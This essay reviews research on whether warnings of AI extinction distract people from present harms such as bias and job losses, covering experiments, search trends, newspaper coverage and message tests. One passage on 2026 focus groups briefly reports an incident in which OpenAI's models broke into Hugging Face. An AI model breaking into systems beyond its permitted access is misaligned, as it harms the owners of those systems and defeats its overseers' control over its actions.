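A more basic problem is that rating scales don't force anyone to choose, so a participant can give both bias and extinction a nine. The distraction argument is about limited resources, such as the time a voter spends on politics. Hoes and Gilardi did measure some outcomes closer to politics, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article tests the distraction argument on the three ratings.

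Concern about extinction may also compete with concern about problems unrelated to AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 statement on extinction. Among those who disagreed, 36 percent said other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up especially often. Richards and colleagues made a similar objection in 2023, warning that fear of AI could draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. A finding that people still worry about biased software doesn't show whether they worry less about these other problems.

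None of the experiments set out to study editors, funders or lawmakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the results count against the simple claim that hearing about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. An official could remain as worried about bias as before but have less time to work on it because of meetings about catastrophic risks.

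The participants also all lived in the United States or Britain. Singh and Vale's complaint was that people in rich countries overlook harm in poor ones, and a general question about bias or job losses doesn't show which countries respondents have in mind. An American could remain just as worried about call centre jobs in the United States without considering those in Nairobi.

### After the warnings of spring 2023

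Warnings of extinction went from rare to common within about ten weeks in 2023, between the call for a pause on 22 March and the one-sentence statement on 30 May. Hinton left Google in early May to warn about the dangers of AI. If such warnings crowd out other concerns, interest in present harms should have fallen afterwards.

Google searches related to present harms mostly rose after the extinction warnings. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) higher in the months after the warnings than in the months after ChatGPT's release. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation and those for Meredith Whittaker by slightly more, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation. On the social network X, Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all gained followers unusually fast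 around the time of the warnings.

But interest in all AI topics was growing, and concern about present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. A simple regression on search data from January 2022 onwards is meant to allow for this by holding general interest in AI constant. Extra interest in extinction then goes with more searches for Bender (0.4 standard deviations) and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI (0.3), but with fewer for copyright (0.3) and slightly fewer for "AI ethics" (0.1). For most of the other topics, the effect could be zero.

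These figures are weak evidence. People search for copyright for many reasons besides AI. The regression also assumes that nothing else drives interest in both extinction and present harms, but one long newspaper article quoting both sides would. Searches for Bender may reflect curiosity about a public quarrel in which she was prominent rather than concern about discrimination. Evidence from funding and policy is also limited. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021, but foundations take months to decide on a grant. The clearest sign of crowding out came from the summit in England that November, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects connected with catastrophe. Its organisers said that bias and misinformation belonged in other international forums.

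Later search data suggest that extinction never held much public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked worldwide searches until September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low, and the summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a 16-year-old's suicide and a chatbot's alleged part in it. Reports of this present harm seem to have raised interest in regulation, which two years of warnings about extinction had not done.

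Newspapers also kept covering present harms. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports on 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. Two people separately judged whether AI was the source of the danger in each sentence. The share in which it was rose from 35 to 64 percent by one person's count and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's. Specific abuses such as fraud seem to account for the rise. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society, as Allaham and colleagues found in their larger collection of articles.

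Opinion pages are a harder test because people use them to argue about what deserves attention. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three readers classified short-term risks as central to 31 pieces and long-term or existential risks as central to 11, while the other 32 made no central argument about risk. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risks increased the most. Neither politicians nor non-governmental organisations wrote any of the 11, and a single mathematician wrote four. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written a piece in the sample whose title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so her colleagues classified that one. A small sample from one country can't show how many pieces on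 bias editors would have printed if nobody had written about extinction.

### Which warnings move people to act

Campaigners have a practical reason to find out whether extinction holds people's attention. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Having to choose meant that people could not rate every message highly. On average, each person saw each message three or four times.

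Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six, although the paper's summary calls it the worst theme "across all demographics". The wording of individual messages also mattered. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the average for that theme.

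The paper came from people who want to build a public campaign. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already published a report on how to engage the public about AI, and the other two work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take catastrophic risk seriously, and hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to audits, testing and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. They weren't looking for a reason to dismiss extinction, so its poor score is more believable, although the result suits the strategy they recommend.

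The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. It also can't test whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. To test that, the researchers would have had to show such warnings to half the participants first, and then see whether messages about jobs lost any of their appeal. The ranking does suggest that messages about extinction do poorly against the others when Americans have to choose. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of anything comparable in their own lives, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for this explanation in the case of AI.

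Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a messaging firm held in July and August 2026, where participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened. The first round's script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard. Many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering. They also began to mention films, including *The Terminator*, though the new script had brought up Hollywood.

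In the first round, participants supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so hearing a warning they didn't believe had not put them off regulation. Engagious now advises campaigners to begin with jobs, data centres and harm to children before moving on to catastrophe. The firm gives no sample size and did not assign people to scripts at random, and because it sells advice on messages, it has an interest in finding one that works. Its results are useful mainly as a sign that reactions from 2024 and 2025 may already be out of date. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about a danger that most of them considered unlikely. People who have heard of a real break-in may react more strongly, and stronger fear might crowd out more of their concern about present harms.

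Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's paper in 2025 and said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had already changed his mind more than a year earlier, and the experiments confirmed his view. Critics who still apply that argument to public opinion would do better to drop the claim that a warning of extinction makes people stop caring about bias or jobs, since the best evidence is against it. They can still argue that extinction makes smaller injustices look trivial by comparison, an idea with some tentative support in Study 2, or that the effect builds up over years. A good test would be to send people warnings for several weeks and then have them divide a fixed sum of money between charities working on extinction, on biased software and on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria.
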